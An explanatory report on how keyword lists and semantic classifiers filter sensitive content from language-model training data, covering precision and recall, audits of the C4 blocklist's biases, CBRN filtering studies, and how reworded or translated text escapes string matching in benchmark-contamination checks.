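# Keyword and semantic filters for sensitive content in AI training data: what each misses, and what filtering does to the trained model

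## What does a content filter do in a training pipeline?

Developers use content filters to remove selected text from a language model's training data, with the aim of producing a model that lacks certain knowledge or habits. They have filtered out sexual content, personal information and abusive language, and more recently technical material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A keyword filter checks a document for strings on a blocklist, which is a list of words, phrases or web addresses. A semantic classifier is a trained model that scores a document by what the text says.

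A common, less expensive alternative to filtering is to train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Anyone who can download the weights can train the model a little further and undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which several hundred steps of such training, or fewer, were enough. Filtering the data is meant to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover by keeping the model from learning it.

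### Where the filters sit

Developers train a model on text in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) on a very large corpus, mostly from the web. Reflection AI pretrained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Midtraining, also called annealing, comes next. It is much shorter and uses a larger share of high-quality and specialist documents. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for annealing.

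Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Beam generated more than 100 million attempts in its largest reinforcement learning run.

Most content filters check each document before it is used in pretraining or midtraining. Developers filter fine-tuning data too. For Beam's safety fine-tuning, Reflection AI used a language model to discard sample answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reinforcement learning has less text for a document filter to check, because the model generates most of the text itself and the developer steers training through the choice of tasks and rewards.

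A developer can also use a different filter at each stage. O'Brien and colleagues trained one of their models with a keyword filter alone in pretraining, then a more discriminating filter in annealing, where scientific text makes up more of the data and careless removal does more harm.

Quality filters in the same pipeline remove much more text than safety filters do. Reflection AI started with 111 trillion tokens of web text, excluding non-English text, and cut them to 9.7 trillion with near-duplicate removal, rule-based filters and quality classifiers. By comparison, a safety filter that removes 8 or 9% of documents removes little. The quality filters also determine which documents reach the safety filter. Reflection AI calculated that a standard set of quality rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in its curated web collections for mathematics, code and science, so a developer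 who applies those rules has already removed much technical writing for reasons unrelated to safety.

### A score and a threshold

Every filter combines a rule that gives each document a score with a threshold above which the developer removes the document. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes its experiments at the AI developer Anthropic this way. A keyword filter's score can be a count. O'Brien and colleagues flagged any document that contained two or more terms from their blocklist, while Chen and colleagues used the density of listed names. A classifier's score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability that the document belongs to the target category.

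The threshold matters as much as the scoring rule. Using the same keyword filter followed by the same classifier, O'Brien and colleagues removed 2.02% of annealing documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 4.96% at 0.0105. Neither setting is correct in itself, because a lower threshold misses less sensitive content but removes more harmless documents.

The main kinds of scoring rule differ enormously in cost. From cheapest to dearest:

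- **Web-address lists** exclude a page because of where it came from, without examining the text.
- **Keyword lists** require only string lookups. According to the project's web summary, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, these run on ordinary processors at trivial cost and clear around 90% of documents.
- **Word-count classifiers**, of which fastText is the usual example, learn a weight for each word or pair of neighbouring words and combine the weights into a score. They ignore most of the word order.
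- **Small neural classifiers** process words in context. O'Brien and colleagues used one called ModernBERT-Large, which they trained on labelled examples.
- **Large language models as judges** receive a written description of the target content and decide whether a document fits it. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus.

Developers combine web address lists, word lists and classifiers. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes this mix as a primary way to keep toxic and sensitive text out of pretraining data. Often a large model labels a sample of the data, and the developer trains a small classifier on those labels and runs it over the full dataset.

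A two-stage filter saves computation by sending only the keyword filter's matches to the classifier for a final decision. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their two-stage filter, applied throughout training, added 0.83% to the computation required for training. About half of the added computation went to generating synthetic data with a large language model, and less than a third went to running the classifier over the corpus.

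A content filter usually removes whole documents, but a developer can instead redact a passage, or keep a category of documents and sample it less often. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens and left the rest of the document in place.

The pipeline also has to replace the text that the filter removes, because a model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that both of their models saw the same number of examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's conduct, replaced the removed documents with random ones from the retained corpus.

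### Precision, recall and rare targets

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts documents. Precision is the share of removed documents that belong to the target content, and recall is the share of all target documents that the filter removes. The two can differ widely. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 of them on target, and a filter removes 98% of the target documents and 7.5% of the rest. Its recall is 98%, but its precision is only about 12%, because it removes 74,250 other documents along with 9,800 target documents.

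| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 74,250 | 915,750 | 990,000 |
| Total | 84,050 | 915,950 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 98%. Precision is 9,800 divided by 84,050, or about 12%, so seven of every eight documents that the filter removes are harmless. Researchers often fold the two numbers into one, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

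F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is about 0.21. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by removing everything.

The low precision comes from the base rate, the proportion of documents that are on target. If the same filter ran on a test set of a million documents, half of them on target, it would remove 490,000 target documents and 37,500 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 93% and F1 to 0.95. Test sets usually have a much higher proportion of target documents than the web does, because testers need enough of them to measure recall. Precision measured on such a test set therefore depends on its mix of documents as much as on the filter.

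O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* on a set in which 36% of documents were on target, and measured a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Their counts imply that the filter flagged about 70% of the off-target documents in that set, but it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining corpus.

The gap arises because the test set's off-target documents were mostly biology papers and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, which are the hardest documents for a word list to clear, whereas most of the web has nothing to do with biology. When the team ran its classifier after the keyword filter, at a threshold of 0.5, the two together removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. If the classifier was right at that setting, about one in nine of the documents flagged by the keyword filter was on target, which is close to the invented example and well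 below the test set's 44%.

Low precision can still be a reasonable choice. *Alignment Pretraining* used a keyword filter that flagged 9.30% of pretraining data and 7.88% of midtraining data. The researchers wanted a corpus almost free of writing about AI, so they favoured recall and accepted losing harmless documents. In an experiment on how a body of text affects a model, missing a document that should be removed harms the comparison much more than removing a harmless one. The researchers considered the method probably unsuitable for a production model.

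### From the label to the model

Precision and recall measure how accurately a filter labels documents, but a developer who filters for safety wants to change what the trained model knows or how it behaves. This change is called the downstream effect. The filter labels a document, the developer removes it, and the model, trained without it, fails to learn something and therefore responds differently when a user asks. Labels are easy to check, while testing the downstream effect directly requires at least two models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, so for most filters developers check only the labels.

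The accuracy of a filter's labels does not by itself determine what the trained model can do. Correctly labeling one page achieves little if a hundred other pages that teach the same fact stay in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Rathi and Radford, who removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, report that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if pretraining uses enough computation.

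Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's better test score did not carry over to the trained model. Their best classifier by F1 was a large language model with a written policy, which scored 0.96, while a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. They added the large model as a second step after the small one and trained a model on the filtered data. The extra step slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They think the likely reason is distribution shift, since a language model wrote all the test documents and real pretraining documents differ from them.

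Reflection AI compared four quality classifiers, two public and two of its own, on how well they agreed with quality judgments. It treated that agreement as only a rough guide, and for its main test it trained a series of models on data ranked by the different classifiers. The classifiers ranked in the same order on both tests. Training with the standard public classifier would have needed about 1.35 times as much computation to match the result from the company's best one.

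One difference is that Reflection AI's tests included a natural sample of the web, while Chen and colleagues used only synthetic documents. Two cases are too few to show whether this explains the outcome, but they suggest that a label score is most useful to a developer who has checked, at least once, that it predicts what happens in a trained model.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely make that check themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public record in August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed, or how they judged success. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, also wrote on the forum LessWrong, while introducing his own team's paper, that he had not seen much about data filtering from open-source model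 developers.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two of OpenAI's open-weight models, is typical in describing the filtering in a single sentence. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. The card does not report how much data the filters removed or their error rates. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets.

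To assess the danger of releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for maximum capability in biology and cybersecurity and compared the results with other models. The comparison helps assess whether the release adds to the risk from models already available, but it can't isolate the filter's effect because it includes no version of gpt-oss trained on the unfiltered data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is similarly general, describing "advanced data filtering processes" for personal information and safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content.

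Reflection AI's Beam report, published a year later, describes quality filtering over several pages, with token counts at each step and the effect on trained models. It covers safety filtering of the pretraining data in one paragraph, with no quantities and no test of success. The company removed duplicates, sexually explicit and similar material, and personal information, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Elsewhere in the report, Beam scores 52% on the text questions of a virology test on which human experts scored 21.1%. That score measures how much virology the model knows, but isolating the filter's effect would require a second Beam trained on differently filtered data.

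The work by Chen and colleagues is one of the few developer reports that measure a filter's effect on the trained model. They trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. The filter lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant loss on the harmless tests.

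## Why does a keyword filter miss a text that has only been reworded or retitled?

If n(d) is the number of blocklist matches in document d, a keyword filter applies this rule:

remove d if n(d) ≥ k

Here k is the threshold. Colin Raffel and colleagues used k = 1 when they built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from a 2019 web crawl, so they removed any page that contained even one listed word. O'Brien and colleagues used k = 2. The builders of the multilingual corpus ROOTS limited the density of matches instead, according to *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024).

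The rule depends only on wording, so two documents with the same meaning can get different decisions. Writers can express almost any idea in many ways, and to catch every version, a developer would need a list with at least k strings from each. The strings that all the versions share are mostly ordinary words, which also occur in millions of unrelated pages.

### How a document loses its matches

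In the simplest case, a writer uses a synonym, and a list that contains "lava" does not match "molten rock". Writers also replace names with descriptions. Most readers would recognize "the mountain that buried Pompeii" as Vesuvius, but a search for "Vesuvius" would not match it. Writers make most of these changes for reasons other than evading a filter. Teachers and journalists, for example, avoid technical terms because their audiences don't know them.

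A filter that looks for the whole word "volcano" also misses "volcanoes", "volcanic" and the misspelling "vulcano". Developers can search for fragments of words instead, but then "lava" also matches "lavatory". Software that converts scanned pages to text adds further errors, because it misspells some words and skips others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that Google's patent archive contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Many of the archive's patents are scans of paper documents.

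Translating an English text into Spanish removes nearly all keyword matches, because an English list matches little in Spanish beyond names and borrowed words. Translating a text into English does not reliably restore the matches, because the translation program may not choose the words that a specialist would use or that the list's compiler expected. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates such patents by machine.

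A new title gets a text past a filter only if the filter ignores the body. Some filters match titles, headings, topic tags or web addresses because these are short and quick to check. Jin and colleagues report that RefinedWeb, another large web corpus, used a list of 4.6 million addresses and also scored each address by the unsafe words in it. With this kind of scoring, changing "volcano-facts" to "mountain-facts" in an address can change the decision even though the page stays the same.

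Lists of whole websites have a similar weakness, because a page that moves to an unlisted site passes until someone adds the new address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a list of about 3.7 million adult-content addresses and domains. The list was originally meant for controlling internet access in schools, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. But rewording a page has no effect on an address list, so there is good reason to use both word lists and address lists, since they miss different things.

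Searches for leaked test questions in training data can miss reworded text, just as word lists do. Dodge and colleagues counted only matches that were exact apart from capitalization and punctuation, so their counts leave out any reworded copies.

### Three versions of one paragraph

Suppose a developer wants to remove writing about volcanoes and uses a list of five words: volcano, magma, lava, eruption and crater. The filter matches whole words, ignores capitalization, counts every occurrence and removes any document with two or more matches.

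The original has the title "Inside a Volcano Eruption" and this text:

> Magma collects beneath a volcano until the pressure cracks the rock above it. The eruption throws ash from the crater, and lava runs down the slopes.

The retitled version has the same text under the title "Why Some Mountains Smoke". The reworded version keeps the new title and changes the text:

> Molten rock collects beneath a mountain until the pressure cracks the ground above it. The mountain bursts open and throws ash from its summit, and the melted stone runs down the slopes.

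| Version | Matches in title | Matches in text | Filter that checks titles only | Filter that checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | Removes it | Removes it (7 matches) |
| Retitled | 0 | 5 | Keeps it | Removes it (5 matches) |
| Reworded | 0 | 0 | Keeps it | Keeps it (0 matches) |

All three versions explain the same process. Rewording can make a text somewhat less useful, since the reworded version lacks the word "magma", which a reader would need in order to look up more. In a two-stage filter, the reworded version would never reach the semantic classifier, however good the classifier was, because the keyword stage would not flag it.

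### A toy calculation

Rewording usually removes some matches and leaves others. A simple model shows how much that matters. The figures in it are invented, and it assumes that matches fall independently through a text, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution with average λ. If the filter needs two matches, the chance that it removes the document is one minus the chance of getting none or exactly one:

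P(n ≥ 2) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

| Average number of matches (λ) | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 6 | 98% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 9% |

If a writer replaces five out of every six listed terms, the average number of listed terms falls from 6 to 1, and the chance of removal falls from 98% to 26%.

Words cluster in real texts, because texts that use a term once tend to repeat it, while others tend to avoid it throughout. If the counts followed a geometric distribution, which is much more spread out than a Poisson, the filter would catch only 73% of texts averaging 6 matches and 25% of those averaging 1. So the Poisson model probably overestimates how many texts the filter catches when the average number of matches is high.

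The average number of matches also grows with length. If a 500-word page averages one match, a 3,000-word page in the same style averages six, so a rule with a fixed k removes long documents most often. The C4 figures are consistent with this. Dodge and colleagues published the corpus with and without its blocklist step, and their totals imply that the list removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, although long pages may also differ in subject. A density rule corrects for length but can miss a short target passage inside a long harmless document.

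### Why not use a longer list?

Adding a term to the list can never lower n(d), so it can't reduce recall. It usually reduces precision, because a developer who lists the most distinctive terms first has only more general ones left to add.

In the toy model, adding terms to the list can raise recall but lower precision. Take a corpus of a million documents with 10,000 on target, and a list that averages one match per target document and 0.1 per other document. A filter that requires at least two matches removes about 2,640 target documents and 4,630 others, for a recall of 26% and a precision of 36%. If more terms raise the averages to 2 and 0.3, the filter removes about 5,940 target documents and 36,570 others. Recall rises to 59%, but precision drops to 14%.

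Harmless documents match partly because words have several senses. On the volcano list, "eruption" also matches medical writing about teeth and rashes, and "crater" matches articles about the Moon. Harmless texts also share vocabulary with harmful ones when they discuss the same subject. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that a medical article on preventing suicide can contain the same phrases as a page that encourages self-harm. No choice of single words reliably separates the two, because they differ in what the author says about the subject.

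Jin and colleagues faced this problem when building WanJuan-CC, an English web corpus from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They compiled lists of about 13 million web domains and 36,289 words, and tried to leave out words that would filter out too much text. To compensate for the cautious word list, they added two classifiers, one for toxic text and one for pornography. Together, the four filters removed 14.3% of the documents that reached them. The team doesn't report a separate figure for the word list, so the effect of its caution is unknown.

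### What the C4 blocklist removed

The best-known study of a blocklist's side effects concerns C4, the corpus Raffel and colleagues used to train the language model T5. Their blocklist came from a project to keep offensive words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. A list that suits that purpose can still be a poor basis for deleting whole pages, because each deletion also removes everything else on the page, whereas suppressing a suggestion loses very little.

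Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 pages that the list had removed and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others contained writing on science, medicine, law and politics.

They then estimated which varieties of English the list removed most often, using a statistical model that assigns each page to its likeliest dialect:

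| Dialect category | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These labels are rough because the model was trained on tweets matched to census data, not on web pages, and words on the blocklist may have influenced some of the labels. Still, the gap between 42% and 6.2% is large. The model labeled 97.8% of the pages that remained after filtering as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English.

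Among mentions of identity, terms for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. These included discussions of same-sex marriage, while the rest of the sample was material the list was meant to catch. The researchers recommended against blocklist filtering for web corpora. They also noted that writers can express hatred through innuendo, without using any listed word.

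Mendu and colleagues later estimated how much harmful content C4 still contained. They sampled a million pages each from C4 and from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind it, and had a language model, GPT-4o, label them. It labeled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages and 2.1% of the C4 pages as toxic. Sexual content fell from 2.2% to 0.5% and self-harm content from 0.9% to 0.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the net fall. Content about illegal activity barely changed, going from 0.8% to 0.7%, and hateful or violent content rose from 0.2% to 0.3%.

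This comparison can't isolate the blocklist's effect, because C4 was also filtered by rules on punctuation, length and language that changed the mix of pages. The labels also contain errors. The GPT-4o method found 79% of the toxic pages in a set of 491 that experts had labelled. But the blocklist was made up largely of sexual words and had few terms relevant to illegal content, so one would expect the large fall in sexual content and the small change in illegal content.

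### Later audits

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran the C4 list and several other filters on fresh samples of Common Crawl. They identified about 128,000 mentions of people in each sample, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions were in sentences each filter would remove. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men.

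Part of this gap reflects the list's purpose, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. The classifiers in the test also tended to remove more mentions of women than of men, so the imbalance is not limited to word lists. The study covers only people with entries in public databases, so it is weak evidence of how the filters treat writing about anyone else.

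The audit shows more clearly that the choice of list determines what kind of content is removed. The C4 list matched mostly sexual words. A second list, drawn from research on hate speech, matched mostly terms about race and women, and removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. One of its five most frequent matches was the harmless phrase "married to".

A follow-up audit found that the same two lists differed in whether they flagged mentions of transgender or cisgender people more often. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The hate-speech list flagged 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, because it contained few terms associated with transgender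 people. These rates cover only sentences that a filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how much of all writing about each group a filter would remove.

Two annotators in that study would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This figure doesn't measure a word list's precision, because two of the four filters were classifiers and the 500 sentences over-represented cases where the systems disagreed. The filters also missed some sentences. Among 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged, a separate safety model classed 2,948 as toxic or demeaning, though some of those classifications may be wrong.

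### What keyword filters do well

The audits were possible because the blocklists were public. Anyone can read a public blocklist, run it on the same text, get the same result, and trace each removal to the entry that caused it. A developer who sees "married to" among the top matches can delete it and measure the difference the same day. A neural classifier's errors are harder to trace to a cause and to correct one at a time.

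Outsiders get these advantages only if the developer publishes the list. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent developers do not release their filters. For hazardous topics, developers also have a reason to keep the list secret, because writers could use a public list to learn which words to avoid.

Keyword filters also need very little compute, and they work best on specialised technical writing. A geologist writing for other geologists can hardly do without "magma", and replacing every such term with a description would make a paper long and vague. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist around such terms. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, extract scientific keywords that were unlikely to appear in general text from 15,231 papers on the target topic. The model then checked each keyword separately for relevance.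 The researchers compared the target papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the target papers, which left 6,178 terms.

The resulting list still worked well on documents reworded in one way. About two thirds of the target documents in the team's test set were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The list caught 98% of all target documents, so it must have caught at least 97% of the rewritten ones, even if every miss was among them. The model was asked to change the format, though, and didn't have to avoid technical terms. An explanation for readers who don't know those terms, or a text by someone who has seen the list, could contain far fewer matches.

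## Does a model learn the same thing from a reworded text?

A reworded document that gets past a keyword filter matters only if the model learns from it what it would have learned from the original. Researchers can test this most cleanly with benchmarks, the public question sets for scoring models, because each question has a known wording and answer. Benchmark questions often leak into training data and inflate the scores, so developers search the data for matching strings and remove them. If a model trained on a reworded question does better on the original, it has learned something that doesn't depend on the exact words.

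### How developers look for leaked questions

The usual check looks for shared n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words). The developer lists every n-gram in each test question, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and removes any training text that contains one of them. This is a keyword filter whose blocklist comes from the test. OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

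One problem in GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give a version that begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". With n = 3, the check compares these sequences:

| Original | Reworded |
|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay | Janet's ducks produce |
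| ducks lay 16 | ducks produce 16 |
| lay 16 eggs | produce 16 eggs |
| 16 eggs per | 16 eggs each |
| eggs per day | eggs each day |

The openings differ in only two of their seven words, but they share no three-word sequence. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 sequences of n words (n-grams), and changing one word alters up to n of them. The full duck question has 52 words, so it has 40 sequences of 13 words, and four evenly spaced changes would alter them all. The reworded version changes far more than that, and the longest run of words it shares with the original is four.

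The check also flags texts it shouldn't. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that match because both offer the same four combinations of "true" and "false" as answers.

### Training on reworded test questions

For their main experiment, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword every question in three benchmarks, and retry whenever the string check still caught the result. The benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs. Yang and colleagues also made translated versions. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 and its programming variant CodeLlama on the altered questions and tested the models on the originals.

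The table shows the results for the models with 13 billion parameters. Training on exact copies of the questions brought every score to 100%, so the last column compares the two gains:

share of gain = (score after altered version − score before) / (100 − score before)

| Benchmark and version | Before | After altered version | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K, reworded | 28.7% | 95.3% | 93% |
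| HumanEval, reworded in Python | 36.0% | 81.1% | 70% |
| MMLU, reworded | 54.8% | 85.9% | 69% |
| MMLU, translated into Chinese | 54.8% | 80.9% | 58% |
| HumanEval, translated into five programming languages | 36.0% | 67.1% | 49% |
| HumanEval, translated into C | 36.0% | 48.2% | 19% |

Rewording within a language kept more than two thirds of the gain. Translation kept less, especially when the model trained on C programs and then had to write Python. All the altered versions scored zero on 10-gram overlap in the team's detection tests, so a developer relying on that check would have let them through.

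However, the researchers trained models on a version of every question, so they couldn't tell whether a model had remembered particular answers or become better at that kind of test. They also trained on the MMLU questions 16 times, far more often than most web pages are repeated in pretraining.

### What catches a reworded question

Yang and colleagues compared string matching with two detectors that respond to meaning. The first, embedding search, turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and flags pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The second uses embedding search only to find the closest candidates, then uses a strong language model, such as GPT-4, to check whether each pair is the same question. They tested the methods on three MMLU subjects, with 100 matching pairs and 100 random ones. The table gives the range of F1 scores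 across the subjects. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram matching | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search, English model | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 |
| Embedding search, multilingual model | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 |
| Language-model judge | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

Embedding search works well for some subjects, but no single similarity threshold suits them all. Unrelated algebra questions resemble one another so closely that a threshold of 0.4 produces many false alarms, while a threshold of 0.8 misses reworded sociology questions. The language-model judge was the only detector that did well on every subject. But half of the test pairs were true matches, so its precision could be much lower in a real corpus.

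Both methods also need the original questions for comparison. A developer filtering out a hazardous subject has no complete list of the texts to look for, and must therefore identify them by their subject.

### How common are semantic duplicates?

Yang and colleagues ran their judge on existing datasets and found reworded versions of 8.5 to 18.9% of HumanEval's 164 problems in samples of three large pretraining corpora. They also found reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in CodeAlpaca, a much smaller dataset that an OpenAI model wrote. Developers can therefore accidentally include test questions in the synthetic data they generate.

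In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) later searched for a wider category, semantic duplicates, which they define as training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training text for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each test item, they retrieved the closest matches by embedding and had a language model judge them.

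Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the harder competition problems in CodeForces. The team found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. The MBPP result is not surprising, because easy tasks recur constantly in code on the web, and it is weak evidence about rarer material.

When the researchers sorted these duplicates by type, only 10% of the CodeForces ones and 19% of the MBPP ones were rewordings in the same language. Another 63% and 43%, respectively, posed a different problem that the same algorithm solves.

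String checks caught very few of the duplicates. The most effective, GPT-4's 50-character match, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Olmo's developers had already run a string check on their data, which may have removed some of the easier cases. String checks are still standard. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the documentation for nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and every method named there was a form of string matching. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a semantic check, without giving details.

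Larger corpora probably contain more near-equivalents. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) embedded 192 million educational web documents and measured how similar each one was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, the similarity rose faster than expected from smaller samples. In a corpus of synthetic text, this happened at about a tenth of that size.

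### Do models remember answers or learn the method?

Spiesberger and colleagues filled the gap in the 2023 experiment by splitting each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half and tested it on both halves. In this table, the ZebraLogic duplicates are plain paraphrases of logic puzzles, the MuSR duplicates are new stories built on the same chain of clues, and the MBPP duplicates give a different Python solution.

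| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Duplicates: trained half / other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.8% / 86.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |

On MuSR, the score rose by about 20 points on both halves, whichever version the model trained on. The model can't have remembered answers to mysteries it had never seen, so it must have learned something about solving this kind of mystery. The training examples included worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. When the team used a weaker model's solutions instead, the scores were about 4 or 5 points lower, so part of the gain came from imitating good solutions. Training on texts that were only similar to the test items barely helped.

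The ZebraLogic result is the main evidence that a model doesn't always learn the same thing from a reworded text. Paraphrasing changed little except the wording, yet training on the paraphrases raised the score on the trained half by only 2.3 points, compared with 11.5 for exact copies. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles, so the result is hard to interpret, but it shows that the large effects from 2023 don't appear everywhere. The MBPP gain on the other half is also uncertain, because the standard errors are around 3.4 points.

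The team then tested a smaller share of duplicates. It estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. It fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, including four reworked versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and compared them with models that saw exact copies or no copies. These are the scores after ten passes through the data. Guessing between the two suspects would score about 50%.

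| Model | Mysteries tested | No copies | Reworked versions | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained on | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | New | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained on | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | New | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Trained on | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | New | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The two Qwen models, made by Alibaba, learned particular answers far better from exact copies than from reworked versions. On new mysteries, the reworked versions helped about as much as exact copies. A model can apparently learn a general method from either version, but how well it remembers a particular answer depends more on the wording. The amount of reworked text per mystery was realistic, but together the reworked versions made up 5% of the training data, a large share for one narrow kind of puzzle.

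A model's memory of a passage weakens gradually as the copies it trains on differ more from the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted ten versions of a 100-token passage into a model's fine-tuning data and tested whether the model's predictions revealed that it had seen the original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.90 when all ten versions were identical and 0.87 when nine of them had four tokens replaced. With 32 tokens replaced in each of the nine, the score fell to 0.68, not far above the 0.59 for a single copy.

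### Facts learned in pretraining

The benchmark results favour exact copies because the test repeats the original wording. Someone asking a model about volcanoes is unlikely to use the words of any page it trained on. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to that situation. The researchers resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series, and inserted short passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, either repeated word for word or newly paraphrased each time. The researchers then measured the probability it gave to the correct endings of sentences, some taken from the passages and some reworded.

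Identical copies produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster. By step 2,000, the two groups had reached a similar level. After training on paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the original ones. For facts learned in pretraining, this is the most direct evidence that rewording reduces learning only slightly.

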